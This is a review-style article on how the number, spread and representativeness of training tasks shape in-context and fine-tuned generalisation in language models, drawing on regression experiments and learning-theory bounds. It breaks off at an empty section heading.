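# How the Design and Diversity of Training Tasks Affect Few-Shot and Zero-Shot Generalisation in Large Language Models

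## Tasks, task distributions and generalisation to new tasks

A large language model is a neural network trained mostly to predict text from the web, books and other sources. It can also do many tasks it was not trained to do. A user describes a task in a sentence, or shows the model a handful of worked examples, and often gets a usable answer. How often depends on the size of the model and the amount of training text, but also on the number and variety of the training tasks and how closely they resembled the new one.

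### Tasks and task distributions

*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines a task as the function that generates the output for a given input. Suppose a developer has trained a model on three tasks: judging whether a film review is favourable, translating English into French, and summarising news stories. A law firm then wants the model to sort contract clauses by type, such as termination, liability or confidentiality. Sorting clauses is a fourth task because it has its own rule linking inputs to outputs. It is a held-out task if the developer deliberately keeps it out of training to test the model on it.

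A task distribution is the set of possible tasks together with the probability of drawing each. In the example, the training distribution gives each of the three tasks a probability of one third and every other task a probability of zero. The target distribution covers the tasks the model will meet in use, which for the law firm are clause sorting, contract summaries and perhaps some translation. Developers can rarely write down the target distribution. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) give the example of all the instructions that people want an AI assistant to follow, and note that training data usually contain only a limited and unrepresentative sample of them.

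Their own experiments therefore use a problem simple enough to specify completely. Each task is a list of eight hidden numbers, w. An input x is also a list of eight numbers, and the correct output is y = w · x + noise, that is, the sum of the products of matching entries plus a small random error. Training draws w from a fixed set of M lists, each equally likely, while the target distribution is a bell curve over all possible lists. The model sees a sequence of up to 16 input-output pairs from one task and predicts each output from the pairs before it. If f(S) is the model's prediction from the context S, its loss on a task distribution T is

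L(T) = the average of (f(S) − y)² over tasks w drawn from T, over inputs and over noise.

Training lowers L on the M training lists, but a user cares about L on the target distribution. A model can score well on the training lists in two ways. In a memorising solution, it stores the M lists in its weights and works out which of them best fits the examples, which fails when the true list is new. In a generalising solution, it estimates w from the examples themselves, which also works for new lists. Training tends to produce a generalising solution only above a certain number or spread of tasks, called the diversity threshold.

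### Zero-shot and few-shot use

The usual terms for using a model on new tasks come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. In zero-shot use, the model gets only a description of the task, such as "Label this clause as termination, liability or confidentiality." In one-shot use it also gets one worked example, and in few-shot use it gets more, typically 10 to 100 in the paper's experiments. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot.

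Examples may help partly by removing ambiguity. Brown and colleagues note that a request for a table of world records in the 200 metres leaves open what the table should include and how it should look. Likewise, the law firm's instruction does not settle where to put a clause that limits damages after termination, but two labelled clauses might. Examples may also teach the model a new rule. Brown and colleagues deliberately chose terms that leave open whether a model learns a task from the examples or only recognises one it met in training, which is the same as asking whether its solution is generalising or memorising.

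There are two ways to give a model a few examples. In-context learning puts them in the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers, and leaves the weights unchanged. Fine-tuning briefly trains the model further on the examples, which changes the weights. For example, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, gave small models 500 training steps on 20 examples of a new arithmetic task. Brown and colleagues reserve "few-shot" for examples in the prompt, but many researchers use the term for both methods.

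In-context learning and fine-tuning do not give the same results. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, gave 18 open models between 1 and 1,024 strings from artificial grammars, either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, and tested whether each model assigned higher probability to new grammatical strings than to near misses. Fine-tuning did better on the grammar the model had seen, and the two methods did equally well on other grammars. Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, also matched the data between the methods, but found that in-context learning can generalise more flexibly. The artificial grammars have syntax but no meaning, which may account for some of the disagreement. Because the methods can differ, a result about training tasks and in-context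 learning may not carry over to fine-tuning on a few examples.

### Where tasks enter training

Pretraining is the longest stage. The model learns to predict a very large body of text, with no labels showing where one task ends and another begins. Brown and colleagues describe the task distribution at this stage as implicit in the text. For example, a web page that lists English phrases beside French ones is a translation exercise, whether or not its writer meant it as one. Even public projects train on a lot of text. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes an open family of models from Swiss universities whose first version learned from 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in over 1,000 languages. The larger of the two new models then trained on 2 trillion more and the smaller on 4 trillion, with images and audio added to the text.

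Developers set the prediction problem in one of two main ways. In next-token prediction, the model predicts each piece of text from what comes before it. Given "The tenant must repair the", for example, it should assign a high probability to "roof". In masked prediction, the developer hides a word or passage and the model restores it from the text on both sides. Given "The ____ must repair the roof", it should supply "tenant". Next-token prediction suits a model that must continue a prompt, and is the training objective of GPT-3 and Apertus. Masked prediction turns each gap into a small question with a known answer, so researchers have also used it to build few-shot tasks from plain text.

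Instruction tuning is further training on many tasks phrased as instructions with answers. In *OPT-IML*, Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022) train the model to predict the next token, as in pretraining, but compute the loss only on the answer. For an instruction s and answer tokens t₁, t₂ and so on, the loss is −Σ log p(tⱼ | s, t₁ … tⱼ₋₁), summed over all examples. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) was an early test of whether instruction tuning helps on unseen tasks. Performance on these tasks rose with the number of task clusters in the tuning data, though the gains appeared only in sufficiently large models. Xu and colleagues used 3.7 million text examples to instruction-tune Apertus 1.5, about a quarter of them mathematics and reasoning, another quarter multilingual conversation and a fifth code and tool use.

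In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts a task without an answer to copy, an automatic check scores the attempt, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. For Apertus 1.5, the check compares a mathematical answer with the known one or runs a program against test cases. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) favours such checks because they need no separately trained reward model, whose errors could swamp the training signal. In a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, Barber and Denain define an environment as the actions open to the model and the surroundings that determine their effects, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program. They define a task as a prompt plus a grader. They also explain that difficulty matters because common algorithms learn by comparing attempts at the same task, so a task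 that every attempt passes or every attempt fails teaches the model nothing.

### The properties behind "diversity"

Researchers use "task diversity" for several properties that can vary independently. The simplest is the number of distinct tasks in training, but papers count tasks differently. *Exploring the Benefits of Training Expert Language Models over Instruction Tuning* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used 36 datasets that came with 296 differently worded prompts, and counted each prompt as a task. Iyer and colleagues use "task" and "dataset" interchangeably and count 1,991 of them. A new wording of the film-review instruction adds a task under the first convention but not the second, so claims about "hundreds of tasks" are hard to compare between papers.

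The spread of tasks is how different they are from one another. The four tasks of judging film, book, hotel and restaurant reviews have much less spread than the three tasks of judging film reviews, translating and summarising. In the regression setting, spread can be measured exactly as an angle. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, treat each task as a direction in space and draw the training tasks from within a chosen angle of one fixed direction. At 15 degrees all the tasks are similar, and at 180 degrees they cover every direction.

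Kwon and colleagues point out that other papers use "diversity" to mean the number of different kinds of task, for instance whether training includes quadratic as well as linear functions. For language tasks, the equivalent is the number of categories, such as question answering or sentiment analysis. Iyer and colleagues have more than 100. Training sets with more kinds of task often have a wider spread of tasks too, but two kinds may be similar, such as detecting rude comments and detecting hostile reviews, and a single kind, such as translation, can cover very different languages.

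Under a fixed training budget, the number of examples per task falls as the number of tasks rises, so an experiment that adds tasks changes two things at once. Raventós and colleagues trained their main model on 128 million sequences, which gives 125,000 sequences per task with 1,024 tasks and 128 with a million. In the experiments of Meng and colleagues, a model trained on eight integer tasks did addition correctly 86% of the time, while one trained for just as long on sixteen tasks did so 35% of the time. Fewer examples per task need not hurt performance on new tasks, however. In *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) traded off the number of instructions against the number of examples of each in a string-rewriting problem. They found that a diverse enough set of instructions produced generalisation even with very few examples of each.

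### Representativeness

Representativeness, unlike these other properties, depends on the tasks that a model will meet in use. It is how closely the training tasks match that target distribution. A model trained on a thousand different questions about film reviews could still serve the law firm badly. Goddard and colleagues drew a new task for every training sequence, so the number of tasks had no practical limit, yet models trained on a narrow range of directions did poorly on directions outside it. Within that range, however, when given only a few examples, these models predicted better than ordinary least squares, the standard general-purpose method. A wide spread of training tasks is therefore useful to the extent that the target distribution is wide.

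Training on a few well-matched tasks can work better than training on many. Meng and colleagues trained models on different sets of tasks, then fine-tuned them on 20 examples of finding the number before a given number. A model trained on eight tasks, including finding the number after a given number, reached 72% accuracy. Accuracy was 17% without that related task and 21% with sixteen tasks that included it. Doubling the sixteen-task model's training, so that it saw as many examples per task as the eight-task model, raised its accuracy only to 36%. These figures are averages over three runs that varied widely, and removing a task also changes how many examples the other tasks get, but the gaps are large.

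Jang and colleagues found something similar in language. They trained an add-on to a 3-billion-weight model on a single task, multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. The resulting model averaged 54.6% on 11 unseen datasets, against 51.4% for T0-3B, a model of the same size trained on about 300 tasks. Two things weaken the result. They chose the winning task from 296 candidates by its score on those same 11 datasets, and only seven candidates beat T0-3B. The advantage was also uneven, as the training task was a good match for only some of the datasets. The single-task model was 12 to 17 points ahead on the three sentence-completion datasets, where a model picks the most plausible continuation. On the five datasets where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, it was at most three points ahead on four and 11 points behind on the fifth.

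### Three levels of generalisation

"Generalisation" covers three levels of difficulty. The easiest is handling new examples of a trained task, such as a film review that the model has not read. A new task from the same distribution is harder. If the developer's three tasks are a sample from everyday work on general text, sorting news stories by topic is such a task. A task from outside the distribution is the hardest, and clause sorting is one if training included no legal text. In the regression setting, the levels correspond to new inputs for an old w, a new w from the range that training covered, and a w from beyond that range. Iyer and colleagues tested the same three levels for language, using new examples of training tasks, new tasks from familiar categories, and tasks from categories that they had held out entirely.

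With real text, the borders between levels are a matter of judgement. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) held out four whole tasks when training T0, but it grouped datasets into tasks mainly by format and called the grouping "an imperfect heuristic". Training and test tasks can also draw on the same text. Iyer and colleagues inspected by hand about 14,000 pairs of training and test tasks that shared passages. Xu and colleagues no longer count LEXam, a set of legal examination questions, as a held-out test for Apertus 1.5, because 1,600 of the questions are among the model's 349,300 RLVR prompts.

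The distance between a new task and the training tasks still affects results. In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025), an instruction-tuned model did better on tasks related to its training tasks than on unrelated ones, and worst on tasks outside every training category. The last group included school mathematics and logical deduction, which may simply be harder, but a comparison of four models with different tuning tasks also found that closeness mattered. Tasks outside the training distribution also vary in how far they are from it. In the linear problems that Kwon and colleagues analyse, a model can solve tasks that had no chance of being drawn in training if they are combinations of the training tasks, and its error grows as tasks move away from those combinations.

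### The kinds of evidence

No single method can vary all these properties in a realistic setting. Small models trained on synthetic tasks let a researcher set the number of tasks, their spread and the examples per task separately, and compare the result with the best possible answer. However, a list of eight numbers has no wording to vary, and results on such lists cannot be converted into figures for instructions. Mathematical analysis can establish how the required number of tasks grows with the size of the problem, which no finite set of runs can settle, but only for a much simplified model. Instruction-tuning experiments use real language and ordinary models, although the model may already have seen much of a supposedly new task in pretraining. For example, contracts on the web have headings over their clauses, so a model may have learned to label clauses before it is tested on that task.

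Pretraining text is therefore worth studying directly to find out which passages produce few-shot ability. Reinforcement learning needs separate experiments because its training signal depends on what the model already does, and a task adds nothing until some attempts succeed and others fail. Masked prediction can supply tasks from any text without a human author, though these tasks may have little in common with what users want. Researchers also need to measure the computing time, and often paid human work, that each added task takes, because a developer could instead use these resources for more examples of existing tasks.

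## Small-model experiments that vary the number and spread of tasks

Most controlled work on the number of training tasks uses the regression problem described above or a close relative. Raventós and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of neural network used in GPT-3 and most other language models, on their fixed pool of M tasks, each defined by eight numbers. Their main model was far smaller than GPT-3, with 8 layers and an internal representation of 128 numbers for each input.

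### The two ideal predictors

The memorising and generalising solutions each have an exact formula, which gives an estimate ŵ of the hidden list. The memorising formula allows only the M training lists and averages them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples well:

ŵ = p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … + p_M w_M, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²)

Here Eᵢ is the sum of the squared errors that list wᵢ makes on the examples so far, σ² is the variance of the noise (0.25 in these experiments), and the weights add up to 1. No predictor has a lower average loss on the training tasks.

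The generalising formula allows every possible list, with probabilities that follow the bell curve. The result is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that fits a line to the examples while pulling the estimate slightly towards zero:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

X is the matrix of example inputs with one row per example, y is the column of their outputs, and I is the identity matrix. No predictor has a lower average loss on the target distribution.

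Suppose each task is defined by a single hidden number w, the training pool contains only w = 1 and w = 3, and a new task has w = 1.8. After five examples with x = 1 and y = 1.8, the memorising formula estimates 1.00, because 1 fits better than 3, and further examples only push it closer to 1. Ridge regression estimates 1.71 and gets closer to 1.8 with every example. Memorising is better when only the training tasks will appear. If the true value is 1, for example, a single noiseless example brings the memorising formula to 1.00 but ridge regression only to 0.80.

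### Where the threshold lies

With 64 tasks or fewer, the trained transformer matched the memorising formula, performing close to optimally on the training tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, its errors on new tasks fell towards those of ridge regression, much faster than the memorising formula's errors did.

The gradual shift might simply reflect how little data models trained on more tasks saw for each one. Every run used 128 million sequences (500,000 steps of 256), so a model trained on 2^15 tasks saw only about 3,900 sequences per task, against 2 million with 64 tasks, and might have memorised its pool if it had seen more. Raventós and colleagues tested this by doubling and then quadrupling the number of sequences per step while keeping the pool fixed. Below about 2^14 tasks (16,384), the extra data moved the model towards the memorising formula and away from ridge regression.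 From 2^15 tasks (32,768) upwards, it moved the model closer to ridge regression, even at some 15,600 sequences per task. The diversity threshold lies between these two numbers, where the effect of more data changes direction. Below it, more data on the same tasks makes performance on new tasks worse. Doubling the number of training steps instead produced the same reversal.

Three results count against the explanation that the transformer handles new tasks only because 2^15 lists cover the space so densely that some stored list is always close to the new one. First, the memorising formula still did much worse than ridge regression on new tasks at that pool size. Second, Raventós and colleagues blurred the formula by replacing each stored list with a small cloud of nearby lists, choosing the cloud width that worked best on new tasks, and the transformer still beat it at moderate pool sizes.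 Third, on tasks halfway between two training tasks, the transformer did as badly as the memorising formula when trained on 2^5 tasks, but as well as ridge regression when trained on 2^15.

### What moves the threshold

The threshold depends on the problem and the model as well as on the pool. When Raventós and colleagues lengthened the hidden list from 8 to 16 to 32 numbers, using a larger model and longer sequences, the threshold rose from roughly 2^14 to 2^15 to 2^16 tasks. The space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the length of the list, so a pool that covered it would have to grow much faster than the threshold did. With 2^20 tasks, the transformer stayed close to ridge regression at every length, while the memorising formula fell further behind as the list grew.

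A smaller model, with 4 layers and a width of 64, had a threshold between 2^11 and 2^12 tasks, about an eighth of the main model's. Making this small model wider or deeper raised the threshold, but widening the main model did not. A plausible explanation is that a larger model can store more tasks, and so keeps memorising as the number of tasks grows, until some other limit takes over. Weight decay, a penalty that shrinks a model's weights during training, consistently lowered the threshold but also made the predictions worse, so it does not replace training on more tasks.

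The models were small enough to train for very long runs, which showed how they changed during training. On a pool below the threshold, a model first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it towards the memorising formula. For pools of up to 2^10 tasks, the step at which it came closest, t*, grew in proportion to M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks, so a pool four times as large roughly doubled t*. This relationship did not hold for larger pools, where the distance to ridge regression was still falling when training ended at 2 million steps. Raventós and colleagues take this change as evidence that models above the threshold follow a different course and are not just slower to memorise. They also acknowledge that training was finite and that the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, fell to zero by the end, so the evidence is not conclusive.

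### Why training moves from one solution to the other

Training can produce a generalising solution before a memorising one, even though memorising gives the lower training loss. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain this by a trade-off between how well a solution fits the training data and how complex it is. They trained transformers on pools of tasks in three settings. One was the regression problem. In another, each task was an urn with its own mix of ball types, and the model predicted the next ball from those already drawn. In the third, the model labelled a noisy item that matched one shown earlier in the prompt. In all three settings, the model's behaviour lay mostly between a memorising and a generalising formula. It moved towards generalising as the pool grew, and at intermediate pool sizes it moved towards memorising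 as training went on.

Their account treats a model's prediction as a weighted average of the two formulas. The weight on the memorising formula is 1/(1 + e^(−η)), where

η = γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔK

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising formula's training loss is. ΔK is how much more complicated that formula is. To estimate ΔK, Wurgaft and colleagues compress the code and data that each formula needs, raise each file size to a power β, and compare the results. They fit α, β and γ to the trained models. The exponent 1 − α is below 1 because networks gain less from each further training step.

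Early in training N is small, the complexity term dominates, η is negative and the model generalises. As N grows, the advantage in loss accumulates and eventually outweighs the complexity. A larger pool delays this moment in two ways. The memorising formula has to carry a longer list of tasks, which raises ΔK, and the two formulas make more similar predictions on the training tasks, which lowers ΔL. Setting η to zero gives the step at which the model is halfway between the formulas:

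N* = (ΔK / (γ · ΔL))^(1/(1−α))

The exponent is greater than 1, so the predicted N* grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks. If ΔL becomes tiny, N* can grow without limit, and a model would then keep generalising however long it was trained.

With only three free parameters, the account fits the trained models very well. Across 72 combinations of settings, with 11 training runs in each, it explained on average 97% of the variance in the regression models' predictions and agreed with 92% of the classification models' labels. It also reproduced the effect of model size. Networks with wider internal layers memorised more, which the formula represents as a smaller penalty on complexity. The measure of complexity is the weak point. In three of the classification settings, Wurgaft and colleagues had to multiply the size of the generalising formula by five to get a good match, because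 the size of compressed code is only a rough guide to how hard something is for a transformer to learn. The account also covers only predictions on sequences from the training tasks and has not yet been extended to new tasks.

The two papers' timing rules describe different steps in training, so they do not necessarily conflict, even though M^0.47 grows more slowly than M and N* grows faster. A model is closest to ridge regression at t*, whereas N* is the later step at which it is equally far from both formulas. Wurgaft and colleagues also checked their rule on urns, while the exponent of 0.47 comes from regression.

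### Whether a large enough pool prevents memorising

Wurgaft and colleagues say Raventós and colleagues were wrong to conclude that, above the threshold, more training only brings a model closer to ridge regression. In their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the transformer kept approaching ridge regression for 100,000 steps, but it approached the memorising formula faster. By relative distance, it was therefore moving towards memorising, and they expect it would eventually memorise, perhaps after very long training.

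Part of this dispute is about which measure to use. A user with a new task cares about the absolute distance to ridge regression, which was still shrinking. The pools were also several times smaller than the 2^11 to 2^12 tasks at which Raventós and colleagues placed the threshold for small models, so the runs may show only the early part of the rise and fall that both papers expect below that threshold.

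Experiments on a different problem suggest there may be two thresholds. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from K fixed ten-state Markov chains, which are random processes where the next state depends only on the current one. A memorising model identifies which of the K chains produced the sequence and recalls that chain's transition probabilities. A generalising model counts what followed the current state earlier in the sequence, which works for any chain.

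With fewer than about 94 chains, the models never learned to generalise from one state to the next. Close to 94, otherwise identical models with different random starting weights either quickly learned the generalising method or had not learned it after 50,000 steps. Gibson and colleagues explain this as a race between a generalising circuit and a memorising one, in which whichever becomes useful first takes over the training signal and leaves little for the other. They tested this by changing how fast the network learned each circuit. Slowing down the generalising circuit roughly doubled the threshold, and giving the network the identity of the chain, which speeds up memorising, raised it about tenfold. Neither change altered the pool of tasks, so the threshold depends on how fast a network learns each solution.

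Between this threshold and a much higher one, the models generalised first and memorised later. The time they spent generalising grew steeply with the number of chains. By extrapolating this growth, Gibson and colleagues estimated that the time becomes infinite at about 7,000 chains, so that the network cannot store the chains however long it trains. Raventós and colleagues would then be correct above this upper threshold, and Wurgaft and colleagues below it. However, no finite run could confirm the extrapolation by showing that a model will never memorise. There is more direct evidence that memorising models identify the task. Gibson and colleagues took the internal summary that a network had formed from one chain's sequence and inserted it while the network read a sequence from another chain. The network then predicted the next state using the first chain's probabilities.

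Two other papers from late 2026 also find that training on more tasks improves generalisation to new ones. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) analyses a simplified model of training that can be solved mathematically. In this model, the loss on new tasks rises during training when the pool of training tasks is small and falls steadily when it is large, and longer inputs require a larger pool. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) studies tasks whose output is a weighted sum of the inputs or a function of that sum. With 1.2 million training prompts, raising the number of tasks from 24 to 192 narrowed the gap between performance on training tasks and on new tasks. In networks that can learn their own internal features, the gap narrowed mainly because performance on new tasks improved, whereas in methods with fixed features it narrowed partly because performance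 on the training tasks got worse.

### The number of tasks or the shape of the pool

All the pools so far were random draws from the target distribution, so larger pools also represented it more faithfully. In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) separated size from representativeness and argue that the benefit comes from representativeness. They began with kernel regression, which predicts by comparing a new input with the training inputs under a fixed rule of similarity and cannot develop internal features. On the regression problem, it goes through three phases as its training data grow. It first predicts with the average training task. It then learns a simple estimate in which w is roughly proportional to the sum of y · x over the examples, which is close to ridge regression when there are many examples. It learns the complicated terms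 that pull its estimate towards the nearest stored task only much later.

The simple estimate depends only on the pool's average and how widely it varies in each direction. The later terms depend on finer details, such as whether the pool is lopsided or has more extreme values than a bell curve. A bell curve is fully described by its average and variation, so a pool that resembles one has few finer details for a model to memorise. On this account, a generalising solution is a partly learned memorising solution, and training reaches it first because it is simpler.

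If this explanation is right, a tiny pool of the right shape should be enough. Turnbull and Simon built such a pool from four tasks, each defined by three numbers. They placed the tasks at the corners of a regular tetrahedron centred on zero, so that they averaged zero and varied equally in every direction. A network with fixed features learned from these four to solve new tasks almost perfectly, and it had not begun to memorise them after a billion training sequences. Each sequence had 96 examples for only three unknowns, which made the simple estimate unusually accurate.

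Their experiment with ordinary transformers is closer to the original one. Every pool contained 256 tasks of eight numbers, with an average of zero and equal variation in every direction. The pools differed in kurtosis, which measures how common extreme values are relative to a bell curve. Models trained on ordinary random draws approached ridge regression and then memorised. Models whose pool had 30% of the usual excess memorised later, and those whose pool had none were still generalising at the end of training. All the pools had the same number of tasks, far below 2^14, so the number of tasks alone does not determine which solution a model learns.

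Turnbull and Simon conclude that how closely the tasks follow a bell curve matters, rather than the number of tasks. This holds for their problem, where the target distribution is a bell curve and the experimenters know it. They raised the representativeness of the pool while holding its size fixed. A developer who cannot describe the target distribution cannot do this, and gets a faithful sample mainly by drawing more tasks, so the number of tasks remains a useful guide in practice.

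### Varying the spread

A large pool of training tasks can still miss part of the target distribution. Goddard and colleagues tested this by limiting the angle of the training directions. Their lists had ten numbers, and each sequence held up to 50 examples. They trained twelve models at angles from 15 to 180 degrees and tested each on narrow bands of directions, all the way to the opposite side of the sphere.

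Without noise, models trained on angles up to about 120 degrees performed poorly outside the training range. Models trained on larger angles did almost equally well in every direction, including those left out of training. With a noise variance of 0.25, this change came at about 135 degrees. An ideal predictor that assumed every task came from the training range could never give an estimate outside that range. Models trained on angles of 45 degrees or more already beat this predictor on the far side of the sphere, so they too had departed from the best solution for their training tasks.

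In ten dimensions, a cap of 120 degrees contains about 94% of all directions and one of 135 degrees about 99%, so the models above the threshold were generalising to a small remainder, although it was the remainder least like the training tasks. The share of directions covered does not seem to determine the threshold, because the change came at about the same angle in three dimensions, where a cap of 120 degrees contains only 75% of directions. The threshold also did not move when Goddard and colleagues varied the number of layers from two to ten. The threshold in the number of tasks, by contrast, rises with dimension.

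To see how the two kinds of diversity interact, they trained 480 models, covering twelve angles and ten pool sizes from 4 to 2,048 tasks, with four models for each combination. The results fell into three regimes:

- With too few tasks, a model did well on its training tasks and failed on new ones, even within the range of training.
- With many tasks from a narrow range, it solved new tasks from inside that range and failed outside it.
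- With many tasks from a wide range, it solved new tasks everywhere.

The borders between the regimes run diagonally, so the number of tasks a model needs depends on how widely they are spread. Models trained on a handful of tasks scattered over a wide range did poorly even on new tasks within that range, presumably because the gaps between the training tasks were too large. All runs had the same length, so a model with 4 tasks saw about 1.9 million sequences of each, and one with 2,048 tasks saw about 3,600. The grid therefore does not separate the effect of the number of tasks from that of the number of examples per task, unlike the experiments by Raventós and colleagues.

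Specialised models beat ordinary least squares on short prompts for the same reason as in the one-number example above. Their training tasks all lay near one direction, so they start with a good estimate when the next task also lies near it. With ten unknowns and fewer than ten examples, many lists fit equally well, and least squares has no way to choose between them. The advantage was clear for angles up to about 90 degrees. It disappeared as the number of examples grew, and the most specialised model, trained at 15 degrees, did worse than least squares on long prompts.

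How far these results extend depends on how one defines similarity between tasks. In a yes-or-no version of the problem, the transition came at about 135 degrees. Goddard and colleagues also tested a nonlinear problem in which each task was a tiny neural network with 12 parameters. The transition came at about 60 degrees when they drew all the parameters from one sphere, and at about 135 degrees when they drew each layer's parameters from a separate sphere. The rule linking inputs to outputs had the same form in both cases, so the threshold angle depends partly on the coordinates used to describe the tasks.

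Goddard and colleagues also point to earlier work in which transformers failed altogether on tasks orthogonal to all the training tasks, and on tasks whose rule had a different form from the trained ones. Kwon and colleagues measure spread by the number of directions that different groups of training tasks do not share, which is distinct from the number of tasks. More spread on this measure also improved generalisation, both in a simplified transformer that they analysed mathematically and in experiments with ordinary ones, and it shortened an early plateau in training.

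### From regression to language

Researchers control the pool of training tasks in these experiments, so they can establish cause and effect. They can also compare a model with the known optimum to see which solution it has learned as well as how accurate it is. A run by Raventós and colleagues took about four hours on a small set of Google's AI chips, so researchers can repeat such runs hundreds of times with different random starts. No experiment on a full language model combines these advantages.

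The task counts from these experiments do not carry over to large language models. A threshold of 2^14 regression tasks cannot be used to estimate how many instructions a developer needs, because the threshold differed by a factor of eight between two small models, and a few hundred tasks were enough in some pools of the right shape. Raventós and colleagues note that it is unclear how to divide a large body of text into tasks or measure their diversity. Language also has no counterpart to ridge regression, because the target distribution is unknown. Language tasks overlap in ways that lists of random numbers do not, so a model that has learned to summarise news may already have much of what it needs to summarise contracts.

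The course of training also seems to differ between small and larger models. The small models shift gradually from generalising to memorising and do not shift back. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, followed two open families of language models, OLMo3 and Apertus, through pretraining and tested whether they inferred a rule from the prompt or fell back on a shallow pattern. One test showed sums whose answers happened to be 1, 2 and 3, followed by a sum whose answer was 8. The 32-billion-weight OLMo3 model got 81% of such questions right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, none after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

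Similar jumps occurred when the prompt reversed the usual labels, for instance by marking favourable reviews as negative. This test resembles the contest between memorising and generalising, because a model can either repeat the association it learned in pretraining or adopt the rule in the examples. Accuracy on ordinary benchmarks stayed steady throughout, and the training text was randomly shuffled, so the overall mix of data did not change between checkpoints. Larger models were more stable on easy tests but jumped in the same way on harder ones. Wen and colleagues suggest that circuits for general rules compete with shallower ones for limited space in the network, and that the particular text in each stretch of training determines which prevail. Gibson and colleagues describe a similar race, but here the dominant circuits keep changing. The experiments did not vary the number or spread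 of tasks, so it is unclear whether more diverse text would make the general rules prevail more often.

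## Mathematical results on how many tasks are needed and how well they must match

Researchers studied this question mathematically long before large language models, under the name "learning to learn". In *Learning Model Bias*, a paper from the mid-1990s, Jonathan Baxter considered a learner that draws tasks at random from a fixed distribution and uses them to choose a bias, meaning the set of rules it will consider for later tasks. With enough tasks and enough examples of each, the chosen bias also suits new tasks from that distribution. The number of examples needed per task is at most of the order of a + b/T, where T is the number of tasks, a reflects the examples needed to learn what is particular to one task, and b reflects those needed to learn what all the tasks share. If a is 10 and b is 1,000, the bound is about 1,010 examples for a task learned alone and about 20 per task for 100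 tasks learned together. *On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin, 2020) credits Baxter's longer paper, *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2000), with the first general guarantees for transferring a shared representation. In this line of work, error on a new task falls as the number of tasks and the number of examples per task both grow.

### Covering every direction

Baxter assumed that training tasks are sampled at random, but developers usually choose them. Tripuraneni and colleagues therefore replaced random sampling with a condition on the training tasks. In their model, every task has the form f(h(x)). All tasks share the function h, which turns an input of d numbers into r features, and each task has its own f, which combines those features. The learner fits h and all the fs on T training tasks with N examples each, then keeps h and fits a new f to k examples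 of the new task. The training data include outputs but not feature values, so the learner finds out nothing about a feature that no training task uses.

Suppose h gives two features of a review, how favourable it is and how formal, and each task puts a weight on each feature. A task that scores favourability has weights (1, 0), and one that scores formality has weights (0, 1). If every training task has weights (1, 0), then however many tasks there are, the learner can replace the formality feature with arbitrary values without increasing its training error, and it will then fail on the formality task.

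Tripuraneni and colleagues measure coverage with a number ν. For tasks that are weighted sums of features, ν is the average squared weight that the training tasks put on the direction they cover least. Equal numbers of tasks at (1, 0) and (0, 1) give ν = 0.5. If half the tasks are at (1, 0) and the other half only 10 degrees away, ν is 0.0076, and if all are identical it is zero. For yes-or-no tasks of this kind, the extra loss on a new task, compared with the best possible rule, is at most of the order of

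(1/ν) · (√(dr²/(NT)) + √(r/N)) + √(r/k)

The formula omits constants and logarithms, so its values are useful only for comparing designs. The table uses inputs of 1,000 numbers, two features, 10,000 examples of each training task and 100 examples of the new task.

| Training tasks | ν | Value of the bound |
|---|---|---|
| None, so the learner has only the 100 new examples | – | 3.2 |
| 100, in two perpendicular directions | 0.5 | 0.30 |
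| 1,000, in two perpendicular directions | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 1,000, in two directions 10 degrees apart | 0.0076 | 4.6 |
| Unlimited, in two directions 10 degrees apart | 0.0076 | 2.0 |

In this setting, using ten times as many tasks improves the bound modestly when the task directions are perpendicular. When the directions are close together, the bound stays above its value for 100 well-spread tasks, no matter how many tasks there are.

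The proof assumes that all tasks draw their inputs from the same distribution, that one set of features serves every task including the new one, and that the learner finds the exact best fit. The first assumption fails for a deployed language model, whose inputs can range from film reviews to contracts. Fitting a new f while keeping the features h fixed is also closer to retraining a network's last layer than to prompting.

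*Transformers as Algorithms* (2023) applies the diversity condition to in-context learning. The learner uses the same procedure for every task to turn a prompt into a prediction, and the training tasks are diverse if a procedure that does well on them is guaranteed to do well on the new task. In the experiments, transfer could work with fairly few training tasks, and it worked better when the new task was closer to them. The paper also notes that transfer may fail if the new task has a longer prompt than any in training, however diverse the training tasks are.

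### The ratio of tasks to dimension

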